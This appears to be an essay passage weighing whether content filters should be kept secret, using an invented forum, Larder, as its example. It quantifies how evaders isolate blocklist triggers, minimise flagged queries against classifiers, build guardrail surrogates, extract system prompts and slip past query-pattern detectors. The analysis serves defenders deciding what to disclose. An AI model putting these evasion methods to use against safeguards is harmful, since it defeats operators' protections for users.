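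A blocklist is more like the code dictionary that Kerckhoffs condemned than the key he recommended. It's long, its entries have meaning, and it's hard to replace once someone copies it.

The two systems also have different users. A cipher's intended recipient holds a key that the enemy lacks. Larder's filter has to answer everyone who sends a message, and it can distinguish a baker from a spice reseller only by what they write, so any answer that helps the baker is also available to the reseller.

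### What else could do the job of a key?

A classifier's threshold is a better candidate for the key than a blocklist, since it's a single number that Larder can change in seconds. But a prober can find messages on either side of it by sending queries. Larder also can't move it freely, because raising it lets more advertisements through and lowering it blocks more innocent messages.

Randomness comes closer. Suppose Larder trains ten different classifiers, and a secret random number picks one to check each message. Even someone with copies of all ten can't predict which one will check the next message. But if three of the ten would pass a particular advertisement, the reseller can keep resending it and will need 3.3 attempts on average to get through. The 2.3 failures matter only if each one has a consequence for the reseller, such as losing an account. Larder could instead run all ten classifiers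 and block the message if any of them flagged it. That would stop this advertisement every time without any secret, although it would also block more innocent messages.

A filter can have a real key if it treats people differently. A medical chatbot might answer questions about drug doses in full for a logged-in pharmacist and cautiously for everyone else. The operator can publish that rule because the protection depends on the pharmacist's password and on the check made before issuing it.

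Some filters need no secret. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended "fail-safe defaults", which means listing what a system permits and refusing everything else. They warned that a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let through things it should block, and that nobody may notice in normal use. A chat room for small children could let them send only phrases from a fixed menu, which has to be public for them to use it. A recipe forum can't work this way, because nobody can list in advance everything a baker might want to ask.

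### What secrecy can do for a filter

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy adviser, examined when it makes sense to hide a defence. He used the example of a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who sees it used will walk around it and can tell others where it is. Computer defences often face attackers who can easily try again and share what they learn. A filter faces such attackers when accounts are free. Test accounts on WeChat were expensive, so each attempt was more like a first one.

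A defender can change the rules often enough that even complete knowledge of the old ones is useless to an attacker, much as Proofpoint constantly updates its spam rules. This helps when the thing to be blocked is short-lived, such as the web address in a current scam, but not when the entry is permanent, like "marzipan".

People defended weak ciphers on similar grounds in Kerckhoffs's day. They argued that military orders mattered for only three or four hours, so a cipher needed to hold out no longer than that. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. He also doubted that an army could keep changing keys throughout a long campaign. Automatic updates largely solve that problem for filters, but his point about later messages still applies, because an evader who finds a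 wording that passes can reuse it until the operator notices.

Swire thought secrecy worked much better for hidden cameras than for pits, because an intruder can walk past a camera without learning that it exists. The equivalent on Larder would be a rule that records suspicious messages but delivers them as usual, like the report-only keywords in TOM-Skype. Such a rule doesn't stop the messages, and if Larder later suspends the sender, people can slowly begin to infer what the rule covers. A member who never learns of the record also can't correct a mistake.

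The best argument I have found for hiding a blocklist is one that Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote. Some people agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance, but still wanted to keep its design secret because this could make an attack harder and, above all, more likely to be detected.

 

If Larder published its list, a spammer could check each advertisement against it privately and send only those that pass. With a secret list, the spammer has to send some flagged queries first, and Larder can count them. This helps only if somebody watches the count and accounts are worth something. It also doesn't help when the spammer guesses a harmless-looking synonym on the first attempt, since that produces no flagged query.

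Controls on cash deposits combine a public rule with private ones. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and because that figure is public, some customers split large sums into smaller deposits to avoid a report. Congress made such splitting a crime, and banks look for it with monitoring rules that they don't disclose. The public threshold remains useful because splitting leaves a record and because the bank has verified the customer's identity, which gives the customer much more to fear than a spammer with a throwaway account.

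### When disclosure helps the defenders

In 2004 Swire turned these ideas into a model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. It asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, and names the four combinations. The examples from Larder are additions:

| Swire's name | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Example on Larder |
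|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | Small | Large | The voucher pattern, which also blocks oven part numbers such as BX-2040 |
| Military | Large | Small | A phrase that moderators added this morning to catch a new scam |
| Information sharing | Large | Large | Web addresses of a fraud ring that also targets Copperpan |
| Public domain | Small | Small | "Marzipan", which anyone can isolate in ten queries |

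The example from Copperpan suggests a third option besides publishing and hiding. Larder can send the addresses to its rival's moderators without showing them to the fraud ring.

Swire concluded that secrecy suits a military setting, where commanders know who the defenders are and can order them to adopt a better defence. Disclosure suits a system with many independent users whom nobody can reach privately or command. Larder's own server looks more like the military case, because its moderators can change a rule for everyone at once. An open guardrail that thousands of developers download is closer to the second case, because a public warning may be the only way to tell them all about a flaw.

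The model is hard to apply precisely. In a blog discussion of the paper, Shostack (2004) objected that it is difficult to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack, and Swire agreed. Swire had compared attackers to stock traders, who quickly exploit any information they can get. Traders need the best information to beat the market, but Shostack suggested that attackers can manage with information that is good enough, especially if they can keep trying. Swire accepted that this, if right, weakened the case for secrecy. Shostack's point is certainly right for an evader, who needs only one message to pass.

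Measurements from software security give advocates of secrecy some support. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks on publicly disclosed software flaws began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. But the total volume of attacks didn't change, which suggests that disclosure mostly moved them earlier. These results may not apply to filters. A software company can make knowledge of a flaw worthless by repairing it, but Larder can't eliminate synonyms for the words it blocks.

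### What outsiders find when they can look

Larder's moderators would probably never notice that their voucher pattern blocks oven part numbers, but a member who sells oven parts would see it at once. Outsiders have found and made public more serious cases that the companies could have found themselves, such as Google's block on "Muslim fashion" and the political words on the Copilot list.

Swire argued on economic grounds that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same. Secrecy protects them from embarrassment as well as from attack, and an outsider can't easily tell which is the motive.

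The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and companies that sold web filters to schools, libraries and parents often encrypted their lists of blocked sites. In October 2000 the Librarian of Congress exempted these lists from the ban, so people could break the encryption to see what was blocked. The exemption lasted six years. It was one of only two granted in 2000, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*.

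In *Censorware DMCA Exemption Reply Comment*, Seth Finkelstein, a programmer who investigated blocklists, argued for renewing the exemption. He pointed out that filter companies advertised by circulating sites, including sex sites, that their competitors had failed to block. In his view, they therefore had little basis to complain that outside investigations of blocklists did social harm.

The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2003 but narrowed it. The wording published by the U.S. Copyright Office excludes lists in software that only protects computers from damage or only blocks email. Swire's model would support much the same distinction, because spammers and virus writers would study an anti-spam or antivirus list closely, while a list of websites that a library blocks matters most to the library's readers.

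The exemption let researchers read a list but didn't require any company to publish one. Library groups asked for another renewal in 2006, and Finkelstein responded in *Censorware Exemption Reply Comment*, but the Librarian let the exemption lapse. More recently, researchers asked for an exemption to study generative AI. Open Casebook's *Week 11* records that the Librarian denied it because law and policy in the area were still emerging.

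### Meta's list of dangerous organisations

Facebook, now Meta, bans groups and people it considers dangerous, and restricts what other users may say about them. It didn't publish the list, so users could break the rule without knowing whom it covered. In January 2021 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a post that Facebook had removed for a quotation attributed to Joseph Goebbels. The Board recommended publishing the list, or at least examples from it.

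The company declined to publish the list, arguing that doing so could endanger employees, create legal risks and help banned groups get around the rules. That October the American news site The Intercept published a leaked copy with more than 4,000 entries. Besides armed groups, it included charities, musicians and people who had died long ago.

The argument about evasion is weak for a well-known group, which learns that it is on the list when Meta removes its page. It is stronger for a front organisation that doesn't yet know Meta has identified it. The argument about employees has nothing to do with how well the filter works, and outsiders have no good way to check it. Neither argument helps a user who wants to discuss a listed politician and needs to know what is allowed.

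The leak could have shown whether publication increases evasion, but only Meta has the logs needed to find out. In 2024 the Board made a more modest proposal, that Meta publish how many entries each tier of the list contains and how many it had added and removed in the past year. Those totals wouldn't reveal any names, so they wouldn't help anyone discover that a charity was on the list by mistake.

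### What AI developers publish and redact

AI developers mostly publish how they built their safeguards and how well these did in tests, but keep the working parts private. In 2025 Anthropic described its constitutional classifiers, which screen prompts and replies for dangerous content. It explained how it trained them from written descriptions of permitted and forbidden material, and reported that they increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, describes a fast classifier that picks out text about biology and a slower reasoning model that judges whether the text is dangerous. Neither company released its classifiers.

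OpenAI came closer to Kerckhoffs's arrangement that October with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that apply whatever written policy a developer gives them. The mechanism is public, and a developer can replace the policy in minutes. But the policy is easier to guess than a key because it consists of meaningful sentences about predictable subjects, and an evader can test guesses on their own copy of the model.

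Two sets of rules now govern some of these disclosures. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories that develop the most capable models agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove details that would make safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the EU's AI Office receives much fuller versions.

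California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety documents. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

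Both sets of rules allow redactions for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Swire later treated whether a disclosure helps competitors and whether it helps attackers as largely independent questions, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. California's requirement to justify redactions gives readers some chance of telling commercial redactions from safety ones, though a developer could satisfy it with a fairly general explanation.

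Both also focus on catastrophic or systemic risks. A developer could comply fully without revealing how often its filter blocks nurses' questions about overdoses, or whether it is more likely to block one religion's name than another's. Researchers still have to probe the filter to learn this.

### What to publish and what to hold back

An operator can safely publish its policy, the categories it blocks and its error rates. Evaders gain little from being told that Larder blocks advertising, because they can already see that it does, while honest members learn what the site expects. Error rates should cover both innocent messages blocked and forbidden ones missed, with separate figures by language and user group, since an average can hide the kind of bias that Hartmann and colleagues found. An operator can usually publish old, stable keywords too, because a prober could isolate them in a few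 queries.

It's reasonable to withhold exact thresholds. An evader with a surrogate or access to scores could use the number to write messages that only just pass, while an honest sender would learn almost nothing from it. It's also reasonable to withhold new entries aimed at a current scam, though usually not for long. Larder could publish them after six months, when the scammers have moved on and outsiders can still check whether the moderators chose fairly. Some lists, such as the addresses of child abuse images that CleanFeed blocked, need to stay secret for reasons unrelated to evasion. An independent auditor can inspect these lists on the public's behalf.

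A claim that a filter is safe should not depend on keeping any of this secret. An operator can check by giving testers the complete rules and measuring how much they get past the filter. Suppose testers who know nothing about Larder's filter get three of 100 voucher advertisements past it, and testers who have read the rules get 60 past it. Larder may still prefer to keep the rules private, and in an ordinary week only about three in 100 may get through. But it should have enough moderators to handle 60, because that many could arrive at once after a leak.

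## How much does secrecy add to the cost of evasion?

Secrecy makes evasion slightly harder for someone who needs to get past one keyword, and much harder for someone who needs a whole list or has to start a new search for every message. How much harder depends mainly on what happens to the sender when a query is flagged and on how many people can reuse the answer. A leak removes nearly all of the added difficulty.

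### Putting a price on not knowing

What secrecy adds is the learning cost, and an evader cares how much of that cost falls on each message:

$$\text{learning cost per use}=\frac{cQ+bAF+W}{U N}$$

On the top line, $Q$ is the number of queries and $c$ is the price of each. $F$ is the number of flagged queries, $b$ is the chance that each one loses the prober an account, and $A$ is the price of a new account. $W$ is the value of the prober's time. On the bottom line, $U$ is the number of times each person uses the result before the rule changes, and $N$ is the number of people who share it.

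The following figures are invented. Suppose that isolating one trigger on Larder takes 35 queries, close to the WeChat average in Lantern's digest, and that Larder blocks half of them. Larder bans an account after ten blocks, and a new account costs $5, so each flagged query costs the prober 50 cents on average. If messages are free and a program does the work, one trigger costs

$$35\times\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{10}\times \$5=\$8.75$$

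or about $9. A prober who wants 1,000 triggers loses 1,750 accounts and pays $8,750, or about $9,000.

A reseller who only wants to advertise saffron doesn't need the other 999 triggers, so secrecy costs this reseller $9 however long the list is. The actual bill would be $10, because the reseller would have to buy two whole accounts, and the second would still be usable but close to a ban. Doing the job by hand, at 30 seconds a message, would also take about 18 minutes.

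Sharing makes little difference to that reseller, but it greatly reduces what each spammer pays to learn the full list. If 500 spammers split the cost, each pays $17.50, which is 17.5 cents per message if each sends 100 messages before the rules change. A spammer who paid the full cost alone and sent the same 100 messages would pay $87.50 per message.

Somebody still has to spend the $8,750 before the list can be shared, and a spammer who has paid for an advantage over rivals may prefer to keep it. This gives Larder some protection that the formula doesn't include. The protection ends if one person sells or publishes the list, or if it leaks from Larder. Then nobody has to repeat the search, $N$ can run into the thousands, and the learning cost per use is practically zero.

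Changing the rules reduces $U$, but not every change hurts the evader. If Larder drops an old word, people who still avoid it lose almost nothing. A prober has to probe again only when Larder adds triggers. If it added 100 a month, keeping the list current would cost $875 a month at the same rates.

The example understates the prober's work because it assumes a supply of blocked messages to start from. These become harder to find as the search goes on, because fewer new texts contain a trigger that the prober doesn't already know. The last hundred triggers would therefore take much more work to find than the first hundred.

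### When guessing is cheaper

The $9 is also a ceiling, because an evader can skip the learning and just reword the message. Suppose a share $s$ of plausible rewordings would pass. Trying them one at a time produces an average of

$$\frac{1-s}{s}$$

flagged queries before one gets through. If half of all rewordings pass, that is one flagged query, or 50 cents at Larder's rates. If only one in 20 passes, it is 19 flagged queries, or $9.50. So isolating the trigger is worth the trouble only when fewer than about one rewording in 18 would pass.

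Secrecy is therefore worth closer to 50 cents than $9 for "marzipan", where almost any synonym gets past the rule. It is worth more when a rule catches most ways of saying the same thing, but such a rule would be hard to evade even if Larder published it.

Swire's model of disclosure has a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attack, but Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that he ranked his factors only as high or low, without numbers. Researchers have since supplied some numbers for filters.

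### Why flagged queries matter most

Most research on attacking classifiers used to count queries as if they all cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is wrong for any filter that punishes people for what it catches. They proposed measuring an attack by

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

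where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of one that the filter catches. The top line of the learning-cost formula is the same sum with the prober's time added.

Debenedetti and colleagues studied attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker has a picture that the classifier blocks, sees only the classifier's decisions, and looks for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the picture pass. They ran existing attacks of this kind on a standard image classifier, treating each picture's original label as the forbidden one. The attack that used the fewest queries needed a median of 328, and the classifier flagged 244 of them. The one that used the most needed 9,731, with 4,975 flagged. The classifier flagged at least half of the queries in every attack, and 84 percent in one.

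This happens because these attacks repeatedly search for the boundary between blocked and passing pictures, many of them by halving. Half of the queries in a halving search are blocked. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the problem to finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. Halving is quickest if there are plenty of eggs, but with only one, the only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time, which takes many drops but breaks only one egg.

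The marzipan essay involved the same choice. Cutting it into 32 pieces risked only two blocked queries, and is the strategy that solves the puzzle with two eggs.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured how many bits of information an attacker gains per flagged query. Swire rated a similar quantity only as high or low. An attacker who searches for the filter's boundary by halving the range of possible positions with each query gains about two bits per flagged query. If there are 10,000 possible positions, an attacker who starts on the passing side and moves one position at a time gains all 13.3 bits from a single flagged query, but may need thousands of queries that pass.

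They rebuilt several attacks on this principle and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One modified attack made only 2 to 3.5 times as many unflagged queries as the original. Another cut flagged queries by less than half but made at least 350 times as many queries in total, which would be worthwhile only if the attacker would accept roughly 1,000 ordinary queries to avoid one flagged query.

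That ratio isn't absurd. The team estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published policies that one account could make between 1,000 and 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. They call this an educated guess, because the platforms reveal little about how their filters work.

### What a secret classifier is worth

The team also tested a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures that another classifier had labelled as unsuitable for work. The existing attack took 225 queries to reach a given level of change to the picture, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The modified version took 311 queries, but the detector flagged only 79.

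The detector was a paid service meant to receive such pictures, so nobody lost an account. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated how many accounts the same attack would use up on a social network, based on Meta's published rule that restricts an account for one day after seven violations. At seven flagged queries per account, the modified attack would use up about 12 accounts and the original about 25.

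At Larder's invented price of $5, that is $60 or $125 for one picture, nearly all of it learning cost. Someone with a copy of the detector could run the whole search at home and upload only the finished picture, with no flagged queries.

An evader has to repeat the attack on the detector for each new picture, so $U$ is close to 1, whereas an isolated keyword trigger stays useful until the list changes. At $60 a picture, 1,000 pictures would cost $60,000, compared with $8,750 for 1,000 reusable keywords. Secrecy therefore seems to protect a classifier's weights much better than it protects a word list.

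The $60 estimate is rough, and probably too high for a patient attacker. A one-day restriction doesn't destroy an account, so the attacker could wait and then continue. However, Meta imposes a 30-day restriction after ten violations and stronger measures after that. An attacker might also try pictures that fool another, freely available model. Debenedetti and colleagues note that this produces no flagged queries during preparation but works only some of the time. Training a surrogate doesn't avoid flagged queries, because the training set has to include pictures that the real filter flags.

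*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that counting accounts understates the risk to the attacker, because even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, who may then respond with rate limits, block lists or human reviewers. How visible these queries are depends on the setting. If a site blocks 1,000 messages on an ordinary day, another 79 would hardly change the total. But if all 79 came from a dozen accounts opened that week, a moderator who sorted blocks by account age would see them at once.

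### Unflagged queries aren't free either

An attacker who tries too hard to avoid flags runs into a different limit. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) use the example of X, formerly Twitter, which allows an account 2,400 posts a day and, they estimate, suspends it after five to ten violations. An ordinary attack, in which half the queries are flagged, would get an account banned after about 20 posts.

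One of the attacks designed to avoid flags makes around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts. The unflagged queries would use up about 400 more if the attacker opened a new account each time the old one reached its daily limit. The attacker could avoid opening those extra accounts by waiting until the next day and using the same one, but the search would then take more than a year.

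Salmani and colleagues adjust the search to a given ratio between the two costs. If a flagged query costs $r$ times as much as an unflagged one, their method splits the remaining possibilities in the ratio $1:r$. When $r$ is 1, this is ordinary halving, and as $r$ grows, it approaches the search that goes up one floor at a time.

On the marzipan essay with $r=10$, the method would take about 23 queries on average, with about two blocked. If each blocked query counts as ten, the total is about 41, compared with 55 for halving. The saving grows with $r$. In the team's own comparison at $r=1{,}000$, the total for halving was about 2.5 times as high. For complete attacks on images, the team reports improvements of up to 40 percent in some settings.

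Attackers now need fewer flagged queries, so an operator who estimates the value of secrecy from an old attack will overestimate it. But these attacks are on images, where an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount. A sentence can't be moved toward the decision boundary in such small steps, and the experiments don't show how much of the reduction in flagged queries would carry over to text.

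Researchers have reported query bills for deployed AI services ranging from under a dollar, for recovering a system prompt, to $85, for Yao and colleagues' guardrail surrogate. These figures leave out the researchers' time and the loss of any accounts that a stricter operator would have closed.

### Making accounts dearer

The most direct way to raise the learning cost is to make accounts harder to replace. If Larder required a verified phone number and this raised the price of an account from $5 to $50, learning one trigger would cost $87.50 and learning 1,000 would cost $87,500. Account restrictions also raised the cost of research on WeChat, and Xiong and Knockel redesigned their algorithm to keep it affordable.

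Verification fails where people sell ready-made accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues cite a market in Facebook accounts as one way around a ban. Larder would pay for phone checks and lose bakers who don't want to give their number. This would raise the price of evasion, but a seller with a thousand phone numbers could bring it down again. Verification also doesn't prevent sharing, which reduces the $87,500 in the same proportion as it did the $8,750.

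Larder could instead ban accounts sooner. A ban after two blocks would raise the price of a trigger from $8.75 to $43.75 without any phone checks, but the filter's mistakes would also get honest members banned. If Larder wrongly blocks 1 percent of innocent messages, an honest member collects two blocks in every 200 messages on average, and ten in every 1,000. A regular in the chat room could easily send 200 messages in a month. An operator therefore has to make its filter more accurate, let old blocks expire, or have a person check them before it can punish flagged queries more severely.

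### Slowing the prober down

In the example, a rate limit of 100 messages a day would never affect the prober, because Larder bans each of the prober's accounts after about 20 messages. A limit low enough to slow the prober would also stop ordinary conversation.

Rate limits work better against a prober who avoids flags, as the example of X illustrates, and against anyone training a surrogate, who may need thousands of answers. In those cases, rate limits make probing take days instead of using up accounts. The prober can shorten that time by using more accounts, so rate limits are most useful when accounts are expensive.

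Delaying bans can hide which behaviour led to them. If Larder bans an account the moment it sends a tenth flagged message, the prober learns the limit and can stop at nine. If Larder waits a week and then closes every account that seems to belong to the same person, the prober can't tell which behaviour gave them away. But a delay doesn't hide the filter's decisions, which are what the prober wants, and a search of 35 queries may take less than a minute. The prober then has the trigger long before the ban arrives, and loses only disposable accounts.

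Larder could instead delay its decisions by holding each suspicious message for ten minutes. Each query in a halving search depends on the previous answer, so 35 queries would take almost six hours. But the prober could search for many triggers at the same time, and the delays would stall members' conversations.

### Recognising a search

An operator can also look for the pattern of queries that a search produces. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early general method for detecting people who are copying an image classifier. For each new picture from a client, the detector measures the distance to the closest earlier picture that got the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly form a bell curve. Someone copying the model usually generates pictures by changing earlier ones in fixed steps, so certain distances turn up far too often. Once it has more than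 100 distances, the detector runs a standard test for a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is bad.

On a classifier for handwritten digits, the detector caught two copying attacks after 120 to 140 queries and a much slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On road signs, it missed one attack completely at the setting that gave no false alarms. A stricter setting caught that attack but often flagged innocent sequences of photographs in which a car approaches a single sign. Larder would have a similar problem with a baker who retypes the same blocked question five times.

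Juuti and colleagues then estimated how many extra queries an attacker would need to evade the detector. Citing Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knew exactly how it worked, including the threshold that the operator was supposed to keep secret. Such an attacker would have to add three to ten dummy queries for every useful one to make the distances look normal. This is a lower bound, because the team calculated which distances the attacker would need without producing pictures to match, and several simple ways of producing them failed.

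That result suggests the detector is reasonably effective against a single account even without its secrets. But the dummy queries add very little to the attacker's cost where ordinary queries are cheap, because they need not be flagged and so can raise $Q$ in the cost formula without raising $F$. The attacker can also divide the work among many accounts, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts defeat the detector entirely.

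Later attacks didn't produce the pattern the detector looks for. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that the detector caught none of 300,000 artificial images used to copy a digit classifier, and that it was too slow for a commercial service. According to *D-ADD* (2025), the detector suits attacks that mix real pictures with altered ones but is insensitive to attacks that query the model with a general collection of unrelated pictures. The detector's failure helps each paper's case, since one was promoting an attack and the other a rival defence. Still, their explanations are plausible, because a test for one kind of unnatural spacing can't be expected to catch queries that are spaced differently.

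Even a perfect detector of this kind would act too late to protect a keyword, because it needs more than 100 queries before it can run its test, and isolating a keyword takes about 35. A simple limit on blocked messages would close the account after 20. Pattern detection is more useful against surrogates, which take so many queries to build that an alarm after a few hundred could still leave the attacker with a poor copy.

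Text would also need its own measure of distance. A halving search is easy to spot because each message is a piece of an earlier one, and a pool of 512 unrelated words doesn't resemble ordinary writing. A prober who tests complete news articles is much harder to distinguish from someone who reads the news.

### Tossing a coin between two classifiers

An operator can also randomise the filter's decisions so that they reveal less about it. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) shows when this helps. It starts with a theorem that weakens the case for relying on one secret classifier. If the operator can efficiently learn to separate good messages from bad ones, an outsider who sees enough of the classifier's decisions can efficiently learn to imitate it.

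Now suppose that Larder has two classifiers and uses one of them with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, choosing afresh for each message. If the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of messages, the best copy an outsider can make will be wrong at a rate of

$$\Delta\min(p,\,1-p)$$

If a filter uses a fair coin flip to choose between two classifiers for each message, and the classifiers disagree on 10 percent of messages, even an outsider with unlimited data will mispredict 5 percent of the filter's decisions.

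Larder's best strategy depends on the evader. Vorobeychik and Li found that if the evader designs a message to get past a particular classifier, the operator should always choose the classifier by tossing a fair coin. If Larder used classifier 1 for 80 percent of messages, the evader would design the message for classifier 1 and fail only when Larder picked classifier 2 and classifier 2 disagreed, which happens 2 percent of the time. With a fair coin, the evader fails 5 percent of the time. Strangely, this result holds even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other.

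Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many messages and aren't designed for one classifier, the operator usually does best to use the more accurate classifier without randomising. Vorobeychik and Li thought spam was closer to this case.

The benefit can be small. The evader fails only 5 percent of the time on the first attempt and can resend those messages, which adds an average of a tenth of a flagged query per message, or 5 cents at Larder's rates. The benefit shrinks further as the classifiers improve, because two accurate classifiers rarely disagree. If each is wrong about 2 percent of messages, they disagree on at most 4 percent, and the evader fails at most 2 percent of the time.

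An experiment with a public collection of Enron's corporate email showed the same thing. The team trained two spam filters on different halves of the available features and switched between them at random. This made the combined filter noticeably harder to copy when the filters had learned from few messages. With more training data, the two filters became more alike and the advantage faded.

Larder could make the two classifiers disagree more by choosing worse ones, but Vorobeychik and Li rightly call this unreasonable in practice. Their calculation may understate the benefit, because they assume that the classifiers disagree as often about an evader's message as about ordinary ones. A classifier that uses different features might well flag a message designed to get past the other. But an evader who knows enough to find a message that both classifiers miss will succeed every time, whichever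 one the coin selects.

### Comparing the four kinds of rule

The table shows what secrecy adds for each kind of rule. Entries marked "measured" are based on an experiment or a field test, and those marked "inferred" are based on reasoning from how the rule works.

| Rule | Learning cost | Evasion cost once known | Loss if leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword or combination | About 35 messages per trigger on WeChat (measured); open-ended for a whole list (inferred) | Usually a trivial change of form on Google's advertising portal (measured) | Small for common words, larger for rare entries (inferred) |
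| Regular expression | 118 queries for a 7-state filter and 433,177 for a 135-state one, plus checks that only a laboratory can answer (measured) | A disguise that readers can undo (inferred) | Rare branches become as easy to read as common ones (inferred) |
| System-prompt rule | Under $1 for one prompt from GPT-4 in 2023 (measured) | Low if the prompt is the only control, since models sometimes ignore it (inferred) | Mostly embarrassment (inferred) |
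| Learned classifier | 79 to 172 flagged queries per picture on a commercial detector (measured) | 10 to 34 changed words on simulated attacks against spam filters from 2005 (measured) | Large, because evaders can test every message in private (inferred) |

The measurements of the effort needed to learn hidden rules aren't directly comparable. The WeChat figure comes from a live platform that banned accounts, while the detector imposed no penalty for submitting hostile pictures. The figures for regular expressions and system prompts come from tests that were easier than most real cases.

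The last column contains no measurements, although it is the one an operator most needs when deciding how much to spend on secrecy. Filling it would require an operator's logs from before and after a leak, and a way to account for other changes at the time. The closest substitute is the finding in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* that disclosure speeds up attacks, but that study concerns software flaws, which a company can repair.

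Based on the table, secrecy seems worth little effort for system prompts and common keywords, which evaders can learn easily and whose leak would do little harm. It seems worthwhile for classifiers, which are also the easiest rules to keep on a server.

### Who gives up

Secrecy probably deters casual users more than determined ones, a difference that averages obscure. A bulk spammer can spread the learning cost over thousands of messages, but someone who wants to post one rude joke would have to spend $9 or 18 minutes on that joke alone, and may decide not to post it.

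The experiments on WeChat, image detectors and spam filters can't confirm this, because the probers were either researchers who didn't lose interest or programs that kept going until they succeeded or ran out of queries. The study of software flaws counted attacks but didn't sort the attackers by how hard they were willing to try.

For some rules, secrecy could instead lead casual users to make more attempts. A member who reads that Larder blocks voucher codes may not bother to post one, while a member who sees only "message not sent" may try four more times out of curiosity. If so, some of them would stumble on a wording that passes.

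An operator could run a fairly simple trial to measure how much harder secrecy makes evasion. Larder could randomly choose half of its blocked senders to see the rule and give the other half a bare refusal. It could then count how many in each group tried again, how many got through, and how many had been blocked by mistake. Members might tell each other what they saw, which would reduce the difference between the groups, but in a large chat room most would never do so.
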